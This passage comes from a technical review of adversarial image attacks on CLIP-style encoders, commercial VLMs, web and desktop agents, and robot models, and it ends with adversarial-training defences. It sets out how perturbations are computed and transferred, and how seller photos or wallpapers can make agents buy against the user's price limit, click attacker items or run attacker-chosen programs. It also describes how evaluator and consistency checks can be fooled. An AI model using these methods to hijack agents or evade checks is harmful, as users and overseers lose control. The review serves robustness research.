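Two separately trained encoders have different weights, but a perturbation can transfer if they agree even slightly on which direction is harmful for each pixel. Let $g_i$ be the effect of channel $i$ on the true class's lead in the surrogate, and $h_i$ its effect in the target. An attack on the surrogate changes each channel by $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, so it changes the target's lead by about

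$$-\varepsilon\sum_i h_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$$

Suppose every channel matters equally and $g_i$ and $h_i$ have the same sign for 55% of channels. The changes to the other 45% help the true class, so the net effect is a tenth of the white-box effect. In the earlier example, changing every channel by one colour step would then lower the lead by 0.0041 instead of 0.041, and cancelling a lead of 0.04 would take about ten steps instead of one. The transferred change still has about 40 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. This estimate is rough because the sensitivities change over ten steps, but it shows why transfer is possible and why it needs a larger budget.

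*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models trained on different data still learn to recognise the same main objects, so perturbations that contain features of those objects also work on other models. The perturbations in *X-Transfer Attacks* offer some support. Those computed on ordinary CLIP encoders often look like buildings with scraps of text, while those computed on encoders trained on satellite images look like satellite images. However, encoders interpret the perturbations differently from people, and CLIP encoders matched some of the building-like ones to unrelated things such as cheese.

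Many systems also use the same encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo share one public encoder, and BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 share another, EVA-CLIP. An attacker who knows or guesses which public encoder a product uses can run a white-box attack on that encoder. When the encoder is secret, as in most commercial VLMs, the attacker has to rely on its similarity to public ones. Inkawhich and colleagues found that attacks transfer only partly between CLIP models of different sizes.

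### One pattern for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on many images. The attacker computes it once, usually by minimising the average similarity between clean and perturbed embeddings over a large set of images:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos(f(x+\delta),f(x))\big]$$

*AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early universal attack on CLIP. It trains a generator network to produce a visible patch that covers a small part of the image. The patch moves the image's embedding away from those of the clean image and its caption. It is also trained to change which other images are the nearest neighbours, because an altered dog photo may no longer resemble other dog photos but still match the text "dog".

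The attacker in *AdvCLIP* needs access to the victim's encoder but doesn't need to know the victim's task. *X-Transfer Attacks* retested AdvCLIP on nine CLIP encoders, which lost only about 3% of their zero-shot accuracy on average.

### Many surrogates

*X-Transfer Attacks* drops the assumption that the attacker has the victim's encoder. Its goal is one pattern that transfers in four ways at once:

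- Across data, it works on different images.
- Across domains, it works on images from other datasets, such as traffic signs instead of ImageNet photographs.
- Across models, it works on encoders that the attacker didn't use.
- Across tasks, it disrupts captions and answers to questions as well as classification.

The attack draws on a pool of up to 64 public CLIP encoders but uses only a quarter of them at each step, which saves computation. It picks the encoders with the highest values of

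$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity between clean and perturbed embeddings in encoder $i$, so it is high for encoders that the pattern doesn't yet fool. The attack has used encoder $i$ in $n_i$ of $n$ selections so far. If $n$ is 1,000, an encoder with $R=0.6$ after 100 selections has a value of 0.97, and one with $R=0.3$ after 20 selections has a value of 1.13. The attack picks the second encoder over the first because it has used it less often, even though the pattern already fools it better.

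The table gives the share of the clean score that models lost at a budget of 12/255. The CLIP column averages nine encoders over eight datasets, and the VLM columns are for captions of COCO images. None of the tested encoders was in the pool.

| Surrogates in the pool | CLIP classification | OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 34.1% | 9.4% | 12.3% | 18.9% |
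| 16 | 69.2% | 39.6% | 21.0% | 23.2% | 44.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 47.1% | 24.2% | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 53.3% | 29.6% | 28.6% | 64.1% |

On classification, increasing the number of surrogates from one to 16 adds 20.8 points, while increasing it from 16 to 64 adds only 6.4. For captions, adding surrogates keeps helping for longer. With 64 surrogates, the encoders lost 97.8% of their accuracy on the blurry images of CIFAR-100, but 63.4% on ImageNet and 57.1% on STL10.

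Most of the gain over a single surrogate in *X-Transfer Attacks* comes from having a varied pool of encoders, since the loss was still 66.9% when the attack chose at random from the pool of 16. The paper instead credits the attack's success mainly to favouring encoders that are hard to fool.

BLIP-2 lost the largest share of its caption score, which counts against the explanation in *VisInject* that BLIP-2's small set of query tokens protects it. LLaVA lost much less than OpenFlamingo although both use the same encoder, so the rest of the VLM matters too. A universal pattern is far weaker than a white-box attack on each image. Malik and colleagues cut one LLaVA version's COCO caption score by 95% at 2/255, a sixth of the universal pattern's budget.

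### One surrogate and a chosen class

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used a single CLIP ViT-B/32 to compute universal perturbations that push images towards a chosen class. With $\psi$ for the text encoder, $y$ for the true class and $t$ for the target, their attack raises

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x),\ \psi(t)-\psi(y)\big)$$

relative to the same similarity for other class names. In other words, the perturbation should move the image embedding in the direction that leads from the true class's text to the target's. Using differences removes peculiarities of the training images, such as a blue tint. The attack also randomly rotates, rescales and partly covers the images, so that the pattern doesn't depend on exact pixel positions.

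At a perturbation limit of 32/255, seven families of ImageNet classifiers labelled an average of 69.7% of images "hen", the target class. Without the random transformations, success fell to between 0.4% and 11.5% on the four families tested that way.

Xu and colleagues then uploaded 100 perturbed ImageNet images to three commercial models, with a budget of 16/255, and asked for a short classification.

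| Answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| The true object and the target | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Both, with the target described as an unnatural layer | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Some other object | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Only the true object | 16% | 20% | 18% |

They count the first two rows as successes, which gives 80%, 64% and 54%. If only the first row counts, the attack worked on GPT-4o 16% of the time.

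Xu and colleagues also tested how visible the patterns are, using ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial robustness. At 16/255, the volunteers rated nearly all the images as normal but judged the perturbation invisible in only 64.5% of them.

### Transfer to commercial models

The NeurIPS study by Li and colleagues provides the strongest published evidence on commercial VLMs from 2025. Their method, M-Attack, computes a separate perturbation for each pair of source and target images. At every step, it takes a random crop of the perturbed image and moves the crop's embedding towards the target's, averaged over three public CLIP encoders that serve as surrogates for the commercial models. Without the cropping, the perturbation fitted the surrogates too closely, so the image ended up closer to the target in their embedding space but fooled commercial models least often.

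Li and colleagues measure success by having the attacked model describe both the perturbed image and the target image. A language model then scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counts as a success. The table shows results for 100 images.

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
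| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

At 16/255 the attack also reached 95% on GPT-4.5, 94% on the reasoning model o1 and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Schlarmann and colleagues' white-box attack needed only 2/255 to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence every time.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 1,000 image pairs and a stricter threshold of 0.5. Its method, FRA-Attack, aligns fine detail in the patch features and smooths the gradient to remove rapid variations, which tend to be specific to one encoder. Both attacks in the table use the same three types of CLIP encoder and a budget of 16/255.

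| Model | M-Attack | FRA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 44.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8% | 50.8% |

Claude was the hardest of the three companies' models to attack in 2025 but the easiest here, so newer models are not always more robust. Turning on step-by-step reasoning barely changed the results. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because the attack corrupts the model's perception before reasoning starts.

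FRA-Attack relies heavily on having several surrogates. With only one CLIP encoder, its success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4 and 23% on Claude Opus 4.6. Xu and colleagues did better with one surrogate, but their test was easier. They targeted a single class on older models and counted an answer as a success even if it also named the true object, whereas FRA-Attack is meant to reproduce the content of an arbitrary image.

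*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports higher success rates, again at 16/255 but with the looser threshold of 0.3. The attack covers parts of the image to find which regions most affect an open VLM's description, then concentrates the perturbation there. Its success rate was 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, without querying those models in advance.

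There are two reasons to doubt Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's figures. They measured a 9% success rate for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas Yuan and colleagues measured 42.1% with a threshold that should make success rarer. Also, 23 of the 24 figures Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give for their own attack at the smaller budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 are identical to those Li and colleagues published for M-Attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Different attacks on different models would hardly agree so closely by chance, so the figures for these budgets are probably a mistake. The study by Yuan and colleagues is the better guide to 2026 models. There appear to be no published transfer tests of the three companies' later models.

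### How much control does the attacker have?

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, especially when the source and target images are paired at random, as *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* points out. For example, the perturbation might have to make the model interpret a photo of a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp.

In Li and colleagues' tests, attacks often made a model describe part of the target image's content, but rarely all of it. They labelled each target image with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". At 16/255, GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of images, at least half for 54%, and all of them for 13%. Attacks that miss their target can still degrade the description. When three older methods failed on Gemini 2.0, 45% to 76% of its descriptions were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

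Untargeted attacks don't always transfer well, though. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which tries to disrupt a VLM's answers in general, succeeded at most 20% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini at 16/255. Success criteria differ between these studies, and no study seems to have directly compared targeted and untargeted attacks using the same images and surrogates.

### Do resizing and compression remove the perturbation?

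Many services shrink or compress uploaded images, but these changes did little to stop attacks on GPT-5 when Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested them on 50 perturbed images. The attacks succeeded 94% of the time without any change, 90% to 96% after JPEG compression and 94% to 96% after resizing. Stronger smoothing reduced success to 64% with a median filter and 56% with pixel averaging.

That paper's other figures have problems, so independent evidence is useful. *X-Transfer Attacks* computed its patterns at 224 by 224 pixels and enlarged them to 364 by 364 for BLIP-2, the VLM whose performance fell most. Resizing therefore doesn't reliably remove a perturbation. Random crops and rescaling during the attack probably help, because they favour patterns that work at many positions and sizes.

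The smoothing results may also overstate the protection, since the attack didn't account for the filters. An attacker who expected a service to smooth its images could include the same filter when computing the perturbation.

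## What can adversarial images do to web agents and robots?

One altered image on a web page can make an agent click the attacker's listing, choose an item the user's instructions rule out, or run a program the attacker wrote. In simulation, changing every camera frame by up to 4/255 made a robot fail all its tasks. Tests on real robots used visible objects, such as a printed patch, and did not show how much of the damage comes through the vision encoder.

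### A seller's photo against a web agent

A web agent is a VLM that controls a browser. At each step, it receives a screenshot, usually with some text from the page, and outputs an action such as a click. An adversarial image that corrupts this output can therefore cause an unwanted purchase. But the attacker controls only part of the screenshot, and the perturbation has to work alongside everything else on the page.

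*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduces 200 attack tasks on a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop in the VisualWebArena test environment. The attacker is an ordinary user, such as a seller, who can alter one image in their own listing by up to 16/256. That image fills less than 5% of the screenshot. In some tasks, the attacker tries to make the agent report something false, such as a wrong colour or price. In others, the attacker tries to make it choose an item, add it to the shopping cart or post a comment. An attack counts as successful only if a script finds the false answer or the intended change to the site.

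The most successful image attack exploited a captioner, a separate open model that describes each picture in text for the main VLM. Wu and colleagues used the captioner's weights to craft images that made it output a message they chose. Against agents without an open captioner, they crafted images to fool four CLIP encoders and relied on those images also fooling the agent. The table shows results with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the main VLM.

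| Source of captions | Attack computed on | Captions with the attacker's message | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open captioner | the captioner | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o itself | CLIP encoders | 38% | 19% |
| No captions | CLIP encoders | – | 10% |

In the captioner attack, the captioner turns an image change that people can hardly notice into ordinary text. The attack succeeded 67% of the time against the older GPT-4V and 31% of the time against GPT-4o. Attackers who could write text directly into the listing did not do much better against GPT-4o, succeeding 40% of the time.

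GPT-4o acted on about a third of the corrupted captions written by the open captioner, but on half of those it wrote itself. The transfer attack may also have corrupted how GPT-4o processed the screenshot, so that the caption and the picture seemed to agree.

Image size also matters. In a simplified test, the CLIP attack succeeded 13% of the time when a small image appeared in a large screenshot beside text describing the original picture. It succeeded 55% of the time with a larger image, a smaller screenshot and no such text. Every run behind the main results began on the page containing the attacker's image, so those results apply only when the agent reaches that image.

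### Running the attacker's program

Operating-system agents control a whole computer instead of only a browser. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked Windows agents built on Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models. The attacker supplies a wallpaper or social media image that fills about a seventh of the screenshot. The perturbation budget is 25/255, though the limit shrinks towards the edges of the wallpaper patch and averages about 3/255 there.

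An attack succeeds if the VLM outputs exactly the program the attacker chose, because the agent's software then runs it. One of the two programs overloads the computer's memory, and the other opens a pornographic website. The attacker needs the VLM's weights to compute the image.

Aichberger and colleagues first computed an image for one user request and one screenshot, which always worked on that pair but never on a different screenshot. They then computed images over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together. On new requests and new screens, these images succeeded every time when the VLM always chose its most likely token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

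Sampling lowers the rate because every token has to be right. The attack stopped once each target token had a probability above 99%. For the website program, which has 52 tokens, that guarantees a success rate of only

$$0.99^{52}\approx 59\%$$

on the inputs used to compute the image. The measured rates on new inputs, 84% and 90%, correspond to an average of about 99.7% to 99.8% per token.

The attack also worked when other parts of the agent changed. With different software for finding buttons and text on the screen, its success rate ranged from 40% to 98% without sampling. When the agent first had to open a browser and find the social media site, the images succeeded 42% to 67% of the time on new screens.

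The attack did not transfer to a different VLM. One image, computed on three Llama models together, worked at least 92% of the time on each of them, even with sampling. It never worked on a fourth Llama model, even though an instruction-tuned version of that model was among the three. Attacks that make a model output an exact program evidently transfer much less well than attacks that make it describe the wrong object.

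Aichberger and colleagues warn that such an image could spread by itself if the program made each hijacked agent post the image again, but they did not test this.

### Overriding a price limit

Shopping agents can fail by choosing the wrong item, without running any unusual program. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) built 200 scenarios based on Amazon, eBay and Taobao, each with one expensive and one cheap item. The user sets a clear price constraint, such as asking for the cheapest option. The attacker is the merchant selling the expensive item, who can alter its photo by up to 8/255. The attack succeeds if the agent selects the expensive item.

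When the attacker had the VLM's weights, the attack succeeded 82% of the time against an agent that uses Qwen-VL and 79% against one that uses LLaVA-1.6. Without an attack, each agent chose the expensive item 4% of the time, and random noise raised this to 7% for the Qwen-VL agent. The attack makes the VLM more likely to answer with the target's screen coordinates and moves the photo's embedding towards the average for 500 cheap products. Against the Qwen-VL agent, neither part alone succeeded more than 45% of the time.

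The attack moves an image embedding towards other image embeddings. CLIP's modality gap, the separation between image and text embeddings, plays no direct part in that step, although Qian and Kang describe the attack as exploiting the gap.

The same approach transferred to GPT-4o (41%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (39%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (35%), compared with 2% for unaltered photos. These figures don't show how well the attacker can steer the choice, because a model picking between the two items at random would choose the expensive one half the time. The attack may just have left some models unable to tell which item was cheaper. The white-box rates are well above half, so the attack did steer the agent in that setting.

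This attacker also knows where the item will appear on the screen, which real merchants may not know. The commercial models had to choose a screen position in a single reply, not complete a purchase.

### From the model's answer to the click

Typically, a web agent's software labels the clickable items on a page, the VLM outputs one of the labels, and the software clicks the matching item. Suppose the attacker's product is item 3 when the attack is computed but item 7 when the user opens the page. An image that makes the VLM output "3" then makes the agent click a competitor's product.

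*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebMirage, an attack designed to handle such changes. It computes one perturbation over many rearranged versions of a page, each with its own labels. It also focuses on the few tokens in the VLM's answer that determine the click, because the software discards the rest. This focus raised average success from 70.4% to 91.9%.

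Han and colleagues ran 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test shop. They replaced images only in their own browser, so the websites never received the altered images. The attacker has the agent's code and the VLM's weights in advance, but during the test controls only one product or profile photo, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. An attack succeeds if the browser carries out the intended click on the attacker's item. Without an attack, the agent chose an item other than the attacker's in every task.

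The table compares WebMirage with adapted versions of three older attacks on four agents. EIA inserts misleading text into the page, VWA-Adv is the attack by Wu and colleagues, and Chameleon is a white-box image attack.

| Attack | SeeAct | WebVoyager | VisualWebArena, text list of items | VisualWebArena, labels on screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | 6.2% | 5.0% | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| VWA-Adv | 14.5% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
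| Chameleon | 16.7% | 17.9% | 18.4% | 16.6% |
| WebMirage | 90.0% | 85.4% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

Han and colleagues say the older attacks scored low because they focused on the model's output instead of the browser's action. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison is not grounds for revising the earlier 31%, because Wu and colleagues had also judged success by the agent's answer or the final state of the site, and they used different VLMs and goals.

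The click usually led to the outcome the attacker wanted. SeeAct made the click in 90.0% of tasks and completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%. Changing the neighbouring items or the layout lowered success by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the VLM and the type of site. WebMirage did worst on home-service sites, where the photos are often smaller, with success rates of 69% to 80%. On shopping sites, halving the perturbation budget to 8/255 lowered success from 93.8% to 73.2%.

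WebMirage mainly threatens agents built on open models. It succeeded 81% to 94% of the time on models closely related to the one used to compute the image, but only 4.5% to 24% of the time on unrelated models. None of these four agent studies tested a commercial model released in 2026. Transfer attacks have changed how GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 describe images, but a model that misdescribes an image doesn't necessarily click the wrong thing.

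### Can the agent catch the mistake?

Some agents use a second model call to check the first. An evaluator reviews the finished task and can trigger another attempt, while a value function scores several possible actions before the agent takes one. Wu and colleagues added each of these checks to the GPT-4o agent with a captioner. Without either check, attacks on this agent succeeded 31% of the time.

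| Added check | Attack on the main model only | Attack on both | Attack on the check only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function | 26% | 38% | 8% |

A check helps when it receives clean information, but if it gets the same corrupted caption as the main model, it can approve the attacker's action or reject a correct one. With 200 tasks, some of the five-to-seven-point differences could be due to chance, but the attacked checks clearly did not make the agent safer.

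A consistency check had a similar weakness. GPT-4o captioned each image again and replaced any caption that conflicted with its own, which cut the captioner attack's success rate to nearly zero. But the CLIP attack put the attacker's message into 38% of GPT-4o's own captions. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate that an attacker who targets the check could succeed up to 38% of the time.

Checking prices separately protected the agent better than replacing its image encoder. Qian and Kang had a separate module verify the price before the agent acted, which lowered attack success from 82% to 12% but also lowered accuracy on unaltered pages from 96% to 88%. Replacing CLIP with an encoder trained on perturbed images lowered attack success only to 58%. The price check suits constraints that software can read as text, but it wouldn't help a user who asks for the best-looking chair.

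Han and colleagues tried replacing item labels with random six-character codes, which an attacker can't predict when making a fixed image. On shopping sites, attack success fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but mostly because the agent could no longer do its task reliably: its accuracy without an attack fell from 100% to 15.9%. Training VLMs to use random labels might restore accuracy, though it could also make them easier to attack again.

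### Pretrained encoders in robots

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA, a widely studied open model, passes each camera frame through DINOv2 and SigLIP. It joins their features and projects them into the space of a language model's text tokens, much as LLaVA does with CLIP's features. The language model then outputs tokens that software converts into movements of the arm and gripper. After each movement, the process repeats with a new camera frame.

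This repetition gives an attack many chances to cause a failure. If an attack ruins 1% of the robot's decisions and the robot can't recover from any of them, its chance of getting through 220 decisions is $0.99^{220}$, or about 11%. For 520 decisions, the chance is about 0.5%. Real robots sometimes recover, but a failure rate near 100% still doesn't mean the attack controls every movement.

### Invisible changes to every camera frame

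*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attacks OpenVLA in LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. The attacker knows the weights of the two encoders and the projection but not those of the language model. The attack uses PGD to push each frame's projected features away from their original direction. The perturbation has to start as random noise because the unchanged frame has maximum similarity to the original features, so the gradient there is zero.

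The table gives the share of failed attempts, with 500 attempts per suite.

| Suite | No attack | Random noise, 4/255 | Attack, 2/255, 2 steps | Attack, 4/255, 4 steps | Attack, 4/255, 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3% | 17.2% | 30.4% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Object | 11.6% | 11.8% | 30.2% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Goal | 20.8% | 22.4% | 36.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Long | 46.3% | 49.2% | 60.0% | 99.0% | 100% |

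The robot already fails nearly half the tasks in the Long suite without an attack, so the attack raises its failure rate less there (to 99.0%) than in the Object suite (to 86.8%). Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the robot's failure rate or on CLIP's classifications.

The results at 2/255 probably understate what an attacker could do at that budget, because Zhang and colleagues ran the attack for only two steps. At 4/255, two more steps removed all remaining successes, and a longer attack at 2/255 might also do much better.

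The attack worked almost as well when it changed only the 10% of image patches that received the most attention, with failure rates of 87.6% to 98.5% after four steps. These patches mostly covered the robot's arm. Because the pattern has to follow the arm and change with every frame, an attacker could not place it in front of the camera and would have to alter the video between the camera and the model. Six steps also take about 0.36 seconds per frame on a high-end GPU, a noticeable delay for a moving robot.

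### Printed patches and textured spheres

An attacker in the physical world can place a patterned object in view but can't adjust it for each frame. The pattern also has to work after printing, under different lighting and from different camera angles, any of which can shift colours by more than 4/255. Researchers therefore allow patterns with strong, visible colours.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tested a printed patch on a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA. The 18 by 18 centimetre patch stood in the workspace facing an overhead camera. Over 50 attempts per condition, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls.

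The attacker doesn't need to observe the whole task. In simulation, Wang and colleagues computed the patch from the first 30 frames, and it caused failure rates of 72.8% to 90.7% across the LIBERO suites. These rates may not be directly comparable with those for the invisible attack. Wang and colleagues report a 12.0% failure rate for an older patch on the Long suite, far below the 46.3% that Zhang and colleagues measured with no attack. Wang and colleagues may have counted only attempts that would have succeeded without a patch.

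Many robots have more than one camera, which could let the model rely on a view that does not include the object. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by using a textured sphere with a three-centimetre radius to attack two VLAs for two-armed robots, RDT and Pi0. Pi0 builds on PaliGemma, which uses SigLIP. The attack needs no access to the models' weights, because it tries small changes to the texture in simulation and keeps those that disrupt the robot more.

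The table shows average success rates. The simulated averages are calculated from the 13 task results because some of the published averages don't quite match them.

| Model | Setting | Without the sphere | With the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDT | Simulation, clear table | 59.5% | 27.2% |
| RDT | Simulation, clutter and varied lighting | 33.2% | 2.0% |
| RDT | Real robot, five tasks | 43.2% | 17.6% |
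| Pi0 | Simulation, clear table | 76.7% | 36.8% |
| Pi0 | Simulation, clutter and varied lighting | 35.7% | 1.8% |
| Pi0 | Real robot, five tasks | 60.2% | 28.4% |

The sphere did more harm when more of the robot's cameras captured it. On a clear table, Pi0's success rate fell by 39.9 points when all three cameras captured the sphere, 31.2 points when two did and 18.6 points when one did. The drop was larger when only the wrist cameras captured it (21.3 points) than when only the overhead camera did (14.9 points). This may be because the wrist cameras have the closest view of the object the robot is handling, but a sphere near the wrists may also be more likely to get in the way physically.

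### What made the robots fail?

An adversarial object can corrupt the encoder's features, but it can also hide something the robot needs or block the arm. Errors may also arise later, when the language model combines the features with the instruction or when software converts the model's output into movement.

The invisible attack gives the clearest evidence about the encoder. It doesn't cover any part of the image, Zhang and colleagues computed it without using the language model, and random noise of the same size had little effect. The failures therefore begin with corrupted visual features. The experiment measured only whether the robot completed each task, so it doesn't show how much the later parts of OpenVLA amplified the damage.

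Wang and colleagues designed the printed patch to shift the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to push the predicted movements in an awkward direction. The patch may therefore exploit the language model and the choice of action as well as the encoders. Their real-robot test had no control with a blank card of the same size, so some failures could have come from the patch blocking part of the scene.

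Their simulations suggest that occlusion isn't the main cause of the failures. In the Spatial suite, a patch computed from 10 frames caused 33.4% of attempts to fail, compared with 73.8% for a patch of the same size computed from 30 frames. In the 30-frame tests, removing either of the two objectives used to compute the patch lowered the failure rate by 10 to 28 percentage points. The patch's pattern clearly matters in simulation, but the real patch may cover a different share of the camera image.

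Yang and colleagues did not test a plain sphere either, and clutter, different materials and varied lighting alone lowered Pi0's success from 76.7% to 35.7%, about as much as the adversarial sphere did on a clear table. However, the sphere's physical presence probably explains only a small part of its effect. Spheres of the same size with a texture designed only to make the arm shake lowered success by 8 to 12 points, compared with 31 to 40 points for the fully optimised texture.

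The real-robot results show that visible patterns can work outside simulation. The sphere's effect on real robots was 81% to 82% as large as in simulation on the same tasks. Yang and colleagues do not state how many real attempts they made, while the printed-patch results come from 50 attempts per condition. These experiments don't show whether an invisible change could still work in the physical world, because the attack at 4/255 was tested only in simulation.

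A direct test of the encoder's role would be to replace OpenVLA's DINOv2 and SigLIP encoders with more robust versions and change nothing else, as Schlarmann and colleagues did with CLIP in LLaVA. None of the three robot studies included this test.

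## Can an encoder be trained to resist?

Training on perturbed images makes an encoder much harder to fool, even for an attacker who has the new weights. Brief training of this kind on a small labelled dataset raises CLIP's accuracy at 1/255 from about 3% to between 20% and 29%, but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images by 10 to 21 percentage points. Much longer training on web data has largely eliminated this drop in accuracy. An encoder from 2025 is about as accurate as ordinary CLIP on unaltered images and keeps most of that accuracy at 4/255.

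### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. For images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most increases the loss. Adversarial training approximates this search with a few steps of PGD, then holds the perturbation fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image.

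The earlier image has similarities of 0.28 to the true class and 0.24 to its closest rival. The true class gets a probability of 98%, so the loss is only 0.018 and ordinary training has little left to correct. If PGD changes the similarities to 0.255 and 0.265, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Adversarial training updates the encoder to reduce this higher loss.

Each PGD step in adversarial training needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so with a ten-step attack, every weight update takes about eleven times as much compute. Most researchers therefore start from a pretrained CLIP model and train it a little further, which is called adversarial fine-tuning.

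### Three losses for fine-tuning CLIP

Chengzhi Mao and colleagues proposed the first method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in 2023. It trains the image encoder $\phi$ to match each perturbed image $z$ with the text for its correct class. As Schlarmann and colleagues write it, leaving out CLIP's scaling factor, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

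The text encoder $\psi$ stays frozen. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that this loss involves only the class names of the tuning dataset, so training can distort the embeddings of other things. They also note that the loss depends only on an embedding's direction, whereas VLMs such as LLaVA use features whose length matters too.

PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning), from 2024, adds two terms that discourage such drift. Let $P_\theta$ be the class probabilities from the encoder in training and $P_0$ those from the original CLIP. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, give the added terms as

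$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(z)\,\|\,P_0(z)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(z)\,\|\,P_\theta(x)\big)$$

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. One term keeps the new encoder's prediction for a perturbed image close to the original encoder's prediction for the same perturbed image, and the other keeps it close to the new encoder's prediction for the clean image $x$. The original encoder's prediction can be wrong, particularly early in training, when the two encoders are so similar that one perturbation causes both to make wrong predictions.

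FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues, drops labels and class texts altogether. With $\phi_0$ for the original image encoder, its loss is

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

Every image within the budget should get the embedding that CLIP originally gave the clean image. If training succeeds, the new encoder also agrees with the old one on clean images, so it can replace CLIP inside a finished VLM without any retraining, as it did in LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the similarities to any text $t$ then hardly change either:

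$$|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))|\le\frac{2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2$$

Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and the new one lies 0.1 away from it. Then no similarity can change by more than 0.02, so a lead of 0.04 can shrink to zero but not reverse. The same argument works with $\phi(z)$ in place of $\phi(x)$, which is why a low FARE loss protects labels that were not used in training. The guarantee depends on the strength of the attack used in training, though, because PGD may miss the worst $z$.

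Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned for two passes over ImageNet, about 2.6 million images in total. They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP originally, even with ten PGD steps per image. Sim-CLIP, another method that needs no labels, instead raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a clean image and its perturbed version.

### The price in clean accuracy

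Xing and colleagues (2025) compared the three methods under the same conditions. They fine-tuned CLIP with each method on TinyImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, using two PGD steps at 1/255. They tested each resulting encoder on the 16 datasets where ordinary CLIP had fallen to 2.7%, generating a new ten-step PGD attack for each one.

| Encoder | Robust accuracy, 16 datasets | Clean accuracy, 16 datasets | Clean accuracy, TinyImageNet |
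|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 2.7% | 61.5% | 57.6% |
| Fine-tuned on unaltered images | 2.9% | 55.8% | 77.1% |
| TeCoA | 26.5% | 40.3% | 70.9% |
| PMG-AFT | 28.8% | 42.3% | 66.9% |
| FARE | 20.0% | 51.0% | 73.6% |

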